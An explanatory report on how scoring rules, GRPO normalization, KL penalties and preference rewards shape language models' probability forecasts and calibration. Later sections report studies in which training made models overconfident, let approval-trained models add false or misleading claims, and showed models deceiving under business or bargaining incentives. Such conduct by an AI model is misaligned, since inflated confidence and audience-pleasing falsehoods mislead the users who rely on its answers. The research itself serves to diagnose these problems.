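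Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 Polymarket questions, better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But a forecaster who said 50% every time would have beaten both with 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded any that were nearly settled according to the market price, but the market itself scored 0.189. Seeing that price helped models much more than training did, bringing every model's score to between 0.186 and 0.215.

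They also had to choose a score for missing forecasts, and set it at 0.55, well below the 0.75 that a model can guarantee itself by saying 50%. The model answered 79% of the questions before training and nearly all of them afterward. A model under this reward can't gain by skipping hard questions, as human forecasters can when they are judged on their average score.

### One reward for research and honesty

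In most of these studies, the researchers chose the news articles for the model, so training could improve only how the model used them. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues also trained the model to search for articles. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a dated news archive and can run calculations before giving its probabilities. The reward is the negative Brier score, with small deductions for badly formatted answers.

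Suppose the articles the model has found support a 70% forecast. One more article in the archive would move that to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances, but the model doesn't look for it and reports 80%. Missing the article worsens its expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04 (the information gap), and reporting 80% instead of 70% worsens it by another 0.1², or 0.01 (the reporting gap). Its expected score is 0.05 worse than that of the best forecast the archive allows, and it recovers the whole 0.05 if it finds the article and reports honestly. The same reward therefore encourages both research and honesty, just as paying a human forecaster by a proper scoring rule rewards studying the charts.

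A human forecaster stops studying when another hour would cost more than it earns. AlphaBet's reward doesn't penalize searching, so the model has no such reason to stop. But training can reinforce a useful search only if the model happens to try it.

Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking about most of them on several dates. On later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. This Brier score sums the errors for every possible answer, so it is much higher than the scores in the table above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with the same tools. When trained on only one date per event, the model scored 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, when there was more left to find out.

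They measured the two gaps separately by saving the articles that the untrained and trained models found, then having each model forecast from both sets without searching.

| Forecaster | With the untrained model's articles | With the trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from the reporting gap. The better articles also slightly improved the forecasts of two models that hadn't found them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

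Training a model only to report forecasts can even reduce how much research it does. Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' method to the same model, giving it fixed articles in training and search tools only in the test. The trained model used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.765. But fewer searches don't always mean worse forecasts. In Afifi and colleagues' study, attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question while calibration improved. The limit was three, so the untrained model had been attempting searches it wasn't allowed to make.

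### How good are AI forecasters in late 2026?

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as expert humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that luck could easily explain. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous contest. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so only the best bots are close to the professionals.

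ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has produced similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. That is a reasonable objection to any precise claim of equality, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots forecast at the same time.

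Beating prediction markets seems harder. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of 527 forecasters had improved on that price by August. After correcting for the number of tests, none had. The superforecasters' median and a system from Cassi AI came closest. A high score on those questions may therefore show mainly that a forecaster knows when to submit the market price unchanged.

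In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that general chatbots are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Alexander's earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that these systems are usually general models inside a program that guides their research. Many of them may therefore not be trained on forecast scores, so their success is weak evidence that such training works.

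### Rewarding profit instead of accuracy

A developer could also let a model trade and reward it for its profit. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests models by having them trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, on the principle that profitable trading requires accurate prediction.

But profit also depends on the price. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 52%. A forecaster who says 49% is off by only 3 percentage points, but she bets against the event and loses an average of 2 cents per contract, while one who says 95% is off by 43 points but bets on the event and gains an average of 2 cents.

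If every trade is for one contract, the forecast affects profit only by being above or below the market price. This is the V-shaped rule again, with its point at the market price, so it rewards research but not exact probabilities.

The incentive changes when a model bets more on stronger beliefs. The Kelly formula, a common guide to bet size, sets the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of a trader's wealth. A trader with $100 who believes 70% when the price is 50 cents should stake $40, which leaves her with $140 if the event happens and $60 if it doesn't. In general, the formula multiplies her money by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. If a developer rewards the logarithm of a model's final wealth, the reward is its log score minus the market's log score, so the model expects to do best by reporting its true belief. But if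 the reward is the money itself, it works like the linear score and favours staking everything. At a price of 50 cents, a model that starts with $100 and believes 70% ends with $116 on average if it reports 70%, and $140 if it reports 100%.

Bet size can greatly affect profit. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied different trading rules to the same 58 forecasts. Staking $10 on each lost 10.7% of the money, and staking more where the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5%. A third rule, which skipped risky trades and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, made 15.9%. Yet the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always saying 50%. With so few trades, the profit may have been luck.

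Good forecasts can lose money too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with market prices on 1,367 events, mostly sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, but one-dollar bets on its forecasts returned an average of only 94 cents. Claude Sonnet 4 had a worse Brier score than Grok-4 but lost less money. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Jang, Kim and Zhang used reinforcement learning to make a trading model's predictions more accurate. The most accurate version lost 14.8%.

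Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study found the reverse. Their trained model's forecasts were worse than Polymarket's overall, but it made a simulated profit of $52 on $433 of one-contract bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market's probability was between 40% and 60%, so the model's forecasts there apparently contained information that the price didn't reflect. But the untrained model also made a profit, which suggests the simulated prices were fairly easy to beat.

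Profit is a natural measure for a buyer who wants to trade, because it shows whether the forecaster adds information to the market price. But even a very large profit can reveal little about skill. Alexander met a founder who said that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believed the claim. That return is equivalent to winning about sixteen even bets in a row while staking everything each time, which about one trader in 65,000 would do by luck. Checking the founder's stated probabilities against a few hundred outcomes would give better evidence of skill than the account balance.

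## Does the training algorithm preserve the scoring rule's incentive?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast has the highest expected score. But a training program converts scores into updates, and the conversion can change which forecast does best. In the training step from the last section, the program subtracted the group's average from each score. Standard GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

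The log scores of the same four chains of reasoning, which ended in 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, have a standard deviation of 0.29 if the event happens and 0.66 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes an update about 3.4 times as large if the event happens, but only 1.5 times as large if it doesn't. As a result, the reward for a bold forecast that comes true grows more than the penalty for one that doesn't. The table shows the average update if such events happen 70% of the time.

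| Stated probability | After subtracting the average | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.09 | −0.73 |
| 60% | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 70% | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| 90% | −0.06 | +0.39 |

Without the division, training favours 70% most and discourages 90%. With the division, it favours 90% most.

### Why subtracting is safe and dividing isn't

A group's average includes the chain's own score, so a chain that scores well slightly raises the average it is compared with, but the honest forecast is still best. In a group of four, a chain's score minus the group average equals three-quarters of the gap between its score and the average of the other three. The chain's forecast can't affect the other three scores, so subtracting their average doesn't change which forecast is best, and the factor of three-quarters only makes the updates smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One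 Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the corresponding identity for groups of any size. Ye and colleagues prove in AlphaBet that the average update keeps its direction under any strictly proper scoring rule.

GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of its group's scores, which depends on the outcome. Ye and colleagues show that this has the same kind of effect as a buyer doubling the Brier penalty on wet days, which moves a forecaster's best report from 70% to 82%. With very large groups, the average update is the one a proper scoring rule would give if the outcomes had different probabilities. These are the true probabilities, each divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores when that outcome occurs, then rescaled to add up to 100%.

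Suppose the evidence supports 70%, and the model's forecasts cluster narrowly around 70% under the Brier reward. Near 70%, a small change in the forecast changes the score by 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 times as much if the event happens, and by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much if it doesn't. The spreads of the scores are therefore in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, which gives

happens: 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.167

doesn't happen: 0.3 / 1.4 = 0.214

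new target: 1.167 / (1.167 + 0.214) = 84.5%.

If the model's forecasts move to 84.5%, the spreads become more unequal and the target moves to 92.7%. If the forecasts follow again, the target moves to 96.7%. Each round multiplies the target's odds by the true odds of 7 to 3, so the target approaches 100%.

This approximation assumes large groups, narrow clusters and the same evidence for every chain, whereas AlphaBet's chains can each find different articles. It shows which way training pushes the forecasts at each stage, but not where they will end up.

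A different proper scoring rule wouldn't avoid the problem. Healy pointed out, about human forecasters, that under any proper rule the gain and loss from a very small change in an honest report must match the forecaster's odds. When forecasts cluster around an honest 70%, their scores therefore have spreads in the ratio 3 to 7 under the log score too, and the target is again 84.5%.

For a fair coin toss, the same arithmetic gives a target equal to whatever value the forecasts already cluster around. If the model's forecasts for coin tosses cluster around 80%, training with the division does not tend to move them toward 50%.

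Ye and colleagues caution that the division doesn't always make forecasts more extreme. If the true chance is 70% but the model's forecasts cluster around 30%, the target is 50%, which is less extreme than the truth. The target moves past 70% later, as the forecasts rise. With more than two outcomes, the division can also change which outcome looks most likely. Suppose three teams have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the model's forecasts differ only in how much probability they move from the favourite to the other two, in equal shares. Under the Brier reward, the scores then vary 1.5 times as much when the favourite wins as when it loses. The target becomes about 31%, 35% and 35%, which makes the favourite look least likely to win.

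The division does less harm in maths, where developers often use GRPO. A maths problem has one right answer, so the spread depends on how often the model finds it. Dividing by the spread changes how much each problem counts in training, but not which answer is right. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the division raises the first group's weight by about half relative to the second's. Bay and Yearick calculate that, across 215,608 maths problems, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division, up from 13.9% without it. A forecasting question is different because it could have either outcome given the same evidence.

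### What the division does to real models

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared four training methods with the log score as the reward. The methods were standard GRPO; GRPO without the division; RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other chains' scores; and PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction.

Their first test used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories. The researchers randomly picked a true probability for each category, and a very simple model had to learn these probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes. The second test used real gene experiments. The language model Qwen3-4B had to give the probability that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The researchers chose equal numbers of strong and weak effects, and tested the model on genes it hadn't seen in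 training.

| Method | Invented questions: ECE | Invented questions: accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy, meaning how often the model put the actual outcome above 50%, would have noticed almost nothing wrong. But on the invented questions, standard GRPO ended up reporting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. The more likely outcome happened about 75% of the time on average, so reporting 99% produces an error of about 24 percentage points, which matches the table. The model also lost some discrimination, since it gave the same forecast for a 55% event as for a 95% event.

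The figure of 0.292 for the gene experiments probably overstates the harm a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec tested standard GRPO at the same late stage of training as the other methods, to find out where its forecasts would end up. Its reward on held-out questions had started to fall much earlier, so a developer who watched that reward could have stopped sooner.

They also explain how the problem develops. If a model's forecasts start evenly spread between 1% and 99%, the scores vary equally under both outcomes and the division does no harm. As the model learns that an event is likely, its forecasts gather above 50%, the scores vary more under one outcome than the other, and the division starts to favour forecasts that are too high.

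Ye and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger model that searched for its own evidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division for both the Brier and log rewards, and kept everything else the same. The table gives Brier scores, again summed over all possible answers.

| Reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

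The untrained model scored 0.731 in AlphaBet's main test, which was better than both models trained with the division. Under the Brier reward, the version with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188 and the version without it gave three, which accounts for about half of the gap between their scores. Unusable answers explain none of the gap under the log reward. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions that both versions had answered properly, the division still made forecasts significantly worse, mainly by making them too extreme. It did not significantly change how often the model's top answer was right.

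In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study, standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many Polymarket questions have nearly certain answers, so this difference alone doesn't prove overconfidence. But the model sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 even though its answer said it might have missed something. Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish.

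So in theory the division can distort forecasts in either direction, but all three studies found that it made them more extreme. The simplest remedy is to leave it out, as AlphaBet's main version does. If a developer wants updates of a steady size, dividing by the spread of scores across a large batch of questions should do much less harm, because the outcome of one question hardly affects that spread. For the same reason, the incentive to misreport under weather forecasters' skill scores shrinks as the record gets longer.

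### The same arithmetic in contests

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation, and these two steps resemble two ways of choosing a contest winner. The ELF lottery subtracts the average of the rivals' scores from a forecaster's score, which keeps honest reporting her best strategy. Dividing her score by the sum of all the scores doesn't preserve that incentive, because the sum depends on the outcome, as GRPO's standard deviation does.

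However, the two divisions usually push forecasts in opposite directions. Witkowski and colleagues explain that dividing by the sum of the scores biases forecasts toward less likely outcomes. When the likely outcome occurs, most forecasters score well, so the sum is large and dividing by it reduces the value of a good score. Suppose two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 70%, and each one's chance of winning is her score divided by the sum of both scores. If one reports 70%, the other does best by reporting about 62.5%, which raises her chance of winning from 50% to 50.3%. In GRPO, the scores of forecasts near an honest 70% are less spread out when the likely outcome occurs, so dividing by the spread increases the value of a good score, and the target rises to 84.5%.

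This comparison applies only to the arithmetic. Contestants may choose their forecasts to beat one another, but the chains in a GRPO group all come from the same model, and no chain benefits from beating the others.

### Do all proper scoring rules train the same forecaster?

Even without the division, the choice of proper scoring rule may affect what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

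They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The model received summaries of earlier news and forecast 7 to 90 days ahead. For each training question, it wrote eight chains of reasoning, and the training program subtracted the group's average score from each score without dividing by the standard deviation. Only the scoring rule differed between the runs.

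Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two belong to the beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2005. A proper score is a kind of average over people who each take precautions when the forecast rises above their own threshold, q. A beta rule gives each threshold a weight proportional to

q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1),

where the buyer chooses α (alpha) and β (beta). If both are 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the rule is equivalent to the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on thresholds around 12.5%, so it suits buyers who act on fairly small risks. Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight near 50%, and suits buyers who mainly want to know which outcome is more likely.

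The table shows the results for five forecasts on each test question. The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
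| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

All five rules improved the model's Brier score, and the first four produced similar results. Beta(8,8) did worst and left calibration almost as poor as before training.

The small differences could easily be luck, because training involves random choices and two runs with the same rule produce different models. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs three times each with different random seeds, and the log-trained models then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than that among the first four rules in the table. The Brier reward's advantage in ranking also disappeared. The log reward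 kept its advantage in calibration, with an average error of 0.043 compared with 0.066, although one of its three runs did no better than the Brier runs.

### Bias, information and noise

Models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement over the untrained model into three parts: bias (how far forecasts are too high or too low on average), information (variation in forecasts that tracks what happens) and noise (variation that doesn't). The table gives each part's contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means training made that part worse.

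| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Under every rule except Beta(8,8), more than half of the improvement came from reducing bias. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of what they learned was apparently that most events in such questions don't happen.

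The log and Brier rewards led to about the same total improvement, but the Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information and the log-trained model's contained less noise. Unlike the differences in overall score, this difference remained when Turtel and colleagues compared the three runs of each. It also fits with the two rewards producing equally good rankings of events on average, since extra information helps ranking and extra noise hinders it.

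Which is better depends on how a buyer uses the forecasts. If he acts on a single answer, low noise is valuable because asking again would give a similar answer. If he combines several answers, some of the noise cancels and the information remains. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained model's from 0.165 to 0.163. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained with different rules, but they didn't test this.

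### Why the same best answer can produce different models

Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probability, but the rules differ in how much a model gains by getting closer to it. Suppose a model says 10% for events that happen 5% of the time, and 60% for events that happen 55% of the time. Under the Brier score, correcting either error improves the model's average score on those events by 0.0025. Under the log score, correcting the first error improves the score by more than three times as much as correcting the second. Under the Beta(8,8) scoring rule, correcting the second improves it by more than 2,000 times as much as correcting the first.

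With unlimited training and a sufficiently flexible model, the weight the rule gives each error wouldn't matter, because the model would eventually correct both. But these runs lasted only 200 steps, and the model had to use the same parameters for every question. Under these limits, a rule that gives more weight to one kind of error will probably lead the model to correct more of that kind. This may explain why Beta(8,8) improved calibration so little on a set of mostly unlikely events.

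The size of the rewards may also matter. Multiplying a model's rewards by ten can act like taking larger training steps, whereas paying a human forecaster ten times as much doesn't change her best report. Turtel and colleagues used the same settings for every rule instead of tuning them for each one.

The amount of reasoning also varied, with answers averaging 363 tokens (words or parts of words) after training with the spherical score and 2,692 after training with Beta(8,8). The runs therefore used different amounts of computing power, even though they had the same number of steps. The study also covered only one model and one set of questions, so it gives developers a reason to test more than one rule but little reason to prefer a particular one.

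### Clipped probabilities

Developers who use the log score set limits to avoid infinite penalties, and the details of those limits affect the incentive. Turtel and colleagues moved any probability below 0.1% or above 99.9% to the nearest limit before scoring it. Honest forecasts still earn the best expected score between the limits, but the score doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000. This matters if the buyer wants forecasts of rare disasters.

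In their experiments with the log reward, Ye and colleagues limited the probability only at the low end. If the model gave the actual outcome less than 0.1%, the reward was the logarithm of 0.1%, about −6.9, but a correct forecast of 100% still earned the maximum reward of zero. As they point out, this rule isn't proper. A model that believes an outcome is 99.8% likely gets an average reward of −0.0144 if it reports 99.8% and −0.0138 if it reports 100%. Reporting 100% also earns more for any other belief above about 99.7%. The gain is tiny, and limiting the probability at both ends removes it. The Brier reward that AlphaBet used for its main results needs no limits.

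GRPO and PPO also use another kind of clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each word. Bereket and Leskovec found that this clipping did not noticeably harm calibration, even with a limit 200 times as tight as usual.

### Penalties for unusable answers

When a model doesn't give a usable probability, the developer still has to choose a reward. A Brier penalty of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%, gives an honest forecaster no reason to withhold her forecast. But an overconfident model that assigns 95% to events that happen 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.36, so training would favour an unusable answer over its usual forecast. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used 0.25 when testing models, but during training they gave unusable answers the worst possible Brier score, 1.

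Ye and colleagues prove that AlphaBet's penalties for badly formatted answers and for calls to nonexistent tools don't change which model is best, as long as some model can both forecast as well as possible and follow the format. They don't claim that the penalties leave each training update unchanged.

Penalties for bad formatting can make it harder to remove GRPO's division. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. After training, 76% of the model's answers had the correct format with the division, and none did without it. This problem did not occur in AlphaBet, so it probably depends on the task and on the size of the format reward. *GDPO* recommends standardizing each reward separately, but doing this to a forecasting score would bring back the distortion.

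The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues also penalized gibberish and could add a bonus for a good explanation. With these safeguards and more training questions, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and gibberish became less common. But a bonus for explanations preserves the incentive for honesty only if the bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability. If a grader finds explanations more convincing when they end in 95% than in 70%, the model is rewarded for exaggerating.

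### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like the original model's. This Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty helps keep the model's writing intelligible, but it also pulls forecasts toward the original model's forecasts.

Suppose the original model's forecasts for a question follow a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the evidence supports 70%. With the Brier reward and a penalty weight of 0.001, the model that maximizes the total reward forecasts 69% on average. The average falls to 66% with a weight of 0.005 and to 53% with a weight of 0.1. If the original model had been overconfident, the penalty would have preserved some of that overconfidence.

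A small penalty needn't do much harm. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in the gene experiments, and three of their four methods still produced well-calibrated forecasts. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues used an initial weight of 0.005 but regularly replaced the original model with the current one as the point of comparison, so the penalty slowed changes without keeping the model close to its starting point. When Turtel and colleagues compared five rules, they left out the penalty so that the scoring rule alone would determine the reward. AlphaBet also has no penalty.

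## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for answers people like?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and most requests to a chatbot don't have one. Nobody can wait to see whether a letter of apology came true. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on a preference reward, which depends on which answers people like better. It usually works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
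2. A person, called a rater, picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with high scores more likely.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula. The reward model predicts that a rater will pick answer A over answer B with probability

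1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Developers train the reward model on the log score of its predictions. It is therefore a forecaster under a strictly proper scoring rule, but it forecasts which answers raters will choose. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose raters pick a confidently worded answer over a cautious one 60% of the time. The reward model that best fits their choices scores the confident wording about 0.41 higher. Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this mild preference. If the original model worded half its answers confidently and the developer uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, the model that maximizes the reward minus this penalty words 98% of its answers confidently.

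Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on raters' choices.

### Where the outcome drops out

Suppose a user asks on Monday whether it will rain on Friday. One answer says 70%, another says 95%, and a rater picks between them the same day. Her choice can depend on the wording, the evidence and whether the number seems plausible, but not on Friday's weather. If h(r) is the average reward for an answer that states probability r, a model that believes b can expect

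b × h(r) + (1 − b) × h(r) = h(r).

The reward no longer depends on the model's belief, b. If raters don't care about the number, the reward works like a flat fee and gives the model no reason either to lie or to be honest. If they like bold numbers, the model earns the most by stating the boldest one they will accept, regardless of the evidence.

A knowledgeable rater can mark down a forecast that ignores the evidence. But the reward then favours forecasts that match her own opinion, so a model may score worse for a forecast that takes into account something she missed. The problem is smaller when raters can check an answer before choosing, as they often can in mathematics.

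### Do reward models favour stated confidence?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this bias. The bias may depend mostly on how uncertainty is expressed, since Gaertig and Simmons found that people disliked advisers who said they were unsure but not advisers who gave probabilities. A reward model may not distinguish between these two ways of expressing uncertainty.

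Leng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a random confidence score to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 out of 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the answer.

They also trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, with an ordinary reward model that could see its stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 41% to 44%, but the reported calibration errors imply that average confidence rose from about 87% to 99%. On school maths problems that it had to answer without showing its working, the trained model was right 10% of the time and claimed almost 100% confidence. (It had claimed about 98% before this training.)

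The evidence that preference training worsens calibration is weaker when the training never asks for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues write that this ordinary training worsens calibration too, but Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in nine of their twelve comparisons, mainly because the model became more accurate rather than less confident. On the maths problems answered with working, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, while the implied average confidence stayed at about 99%.

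### How well calibrated are chatbots now?

The best-known evidence that this kind of training harms calibration is a set of charts OpenAI published in 2023, showing GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints them. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the final model was less so. Confidence here means the probabilities GPT-4 assigned internally to the letters A to D, which can differ from the confidence a model states in words.

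A likely explanation is that pretraining uses a proper scoring rule and preference training doesn't. During pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a text and receives the log score of its prediction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, another small open model. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers had both learned from the log score. Both were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO.

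But training after pretraining doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across model sizes, the finished versions of Qwen3 had lower calibration error than the pretrained ones and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers combine several methods after pretraining, so another method may have offset any harm from training on people's preferences.

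Models tested in 2026 were still often overconfident, especially in forecasts. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model tested was overconfident when predicting dates or answering yes-or-no forecasting questions. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions will also be well calibrated on forecasts.

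In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Still, its estimates were somewhat higher for the easier conjectures. It solved three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%, and only two of the 42 it rated below 60%. A buyer of such forecasts could correct them with enough past results.

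A model's wording is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but 40% of the answers without a hedge were wrong too.

These studies measured finished models, whose developers had used preference rewards, correctness rewards and many other training methods. They show that the models are overconfident, but not how much of that overconfidence comes from raters' preferences.

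### What happens when models compete for an audience?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models only on approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each item. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to produce the majority's choice and, in one version, also to predict the audience's comments.

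They tested that version on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. They repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The last two columns show the relative change in false claims for each audience.

| Task and model | Wins against original model | False claims before | False claims after | Change, first audience | Change, second audience |
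|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more truthful.

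Some of the large percentage increases reflect small counts. Qwen's 40% increase in misleading sales pitches, for example, amounts to about four extra products out of 1,024. The margins of error that El and Zou report come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. The most consistent change was in tone, since populist campaign rhetoric increased in all eight comparisons across models, training methods and audiences.

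In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, real people also preferred the trained Llama's version to the original's 56% of the time. But the simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or articles they were based on, so it could not reliably penalize made-up claims. El and Zou note that real users might penalize them.

There seems to be no independent replication yet, but related work is consistent with the finding. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived in 21% of cases before further training, 23% to 25% after training that favoured a business's interests, and 17% to 18% after training that favoured honesty. The paper treats these small differences only as evidence of the effect's direction. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception among agents in simulated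 bargaining, and warns that agents trained to make money could do the same.

### How do raters compare with a tipster's followers?

A rater judges an answer before the outcome is known, much as a subscriber pays a tipster before the race, so both reward advice that seems good. The tipster has a better incentive to be accurate in one respect, because subscribers who lose money can leave, while a rater usually doesn't find out how the forecast turned out.

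El and Zou's experiment also addresses whether advisers change what they say to please an audience, which the StockTwits data couldn't show. Each trained model started as a copy of the original, so any difference beyond chance came from training.

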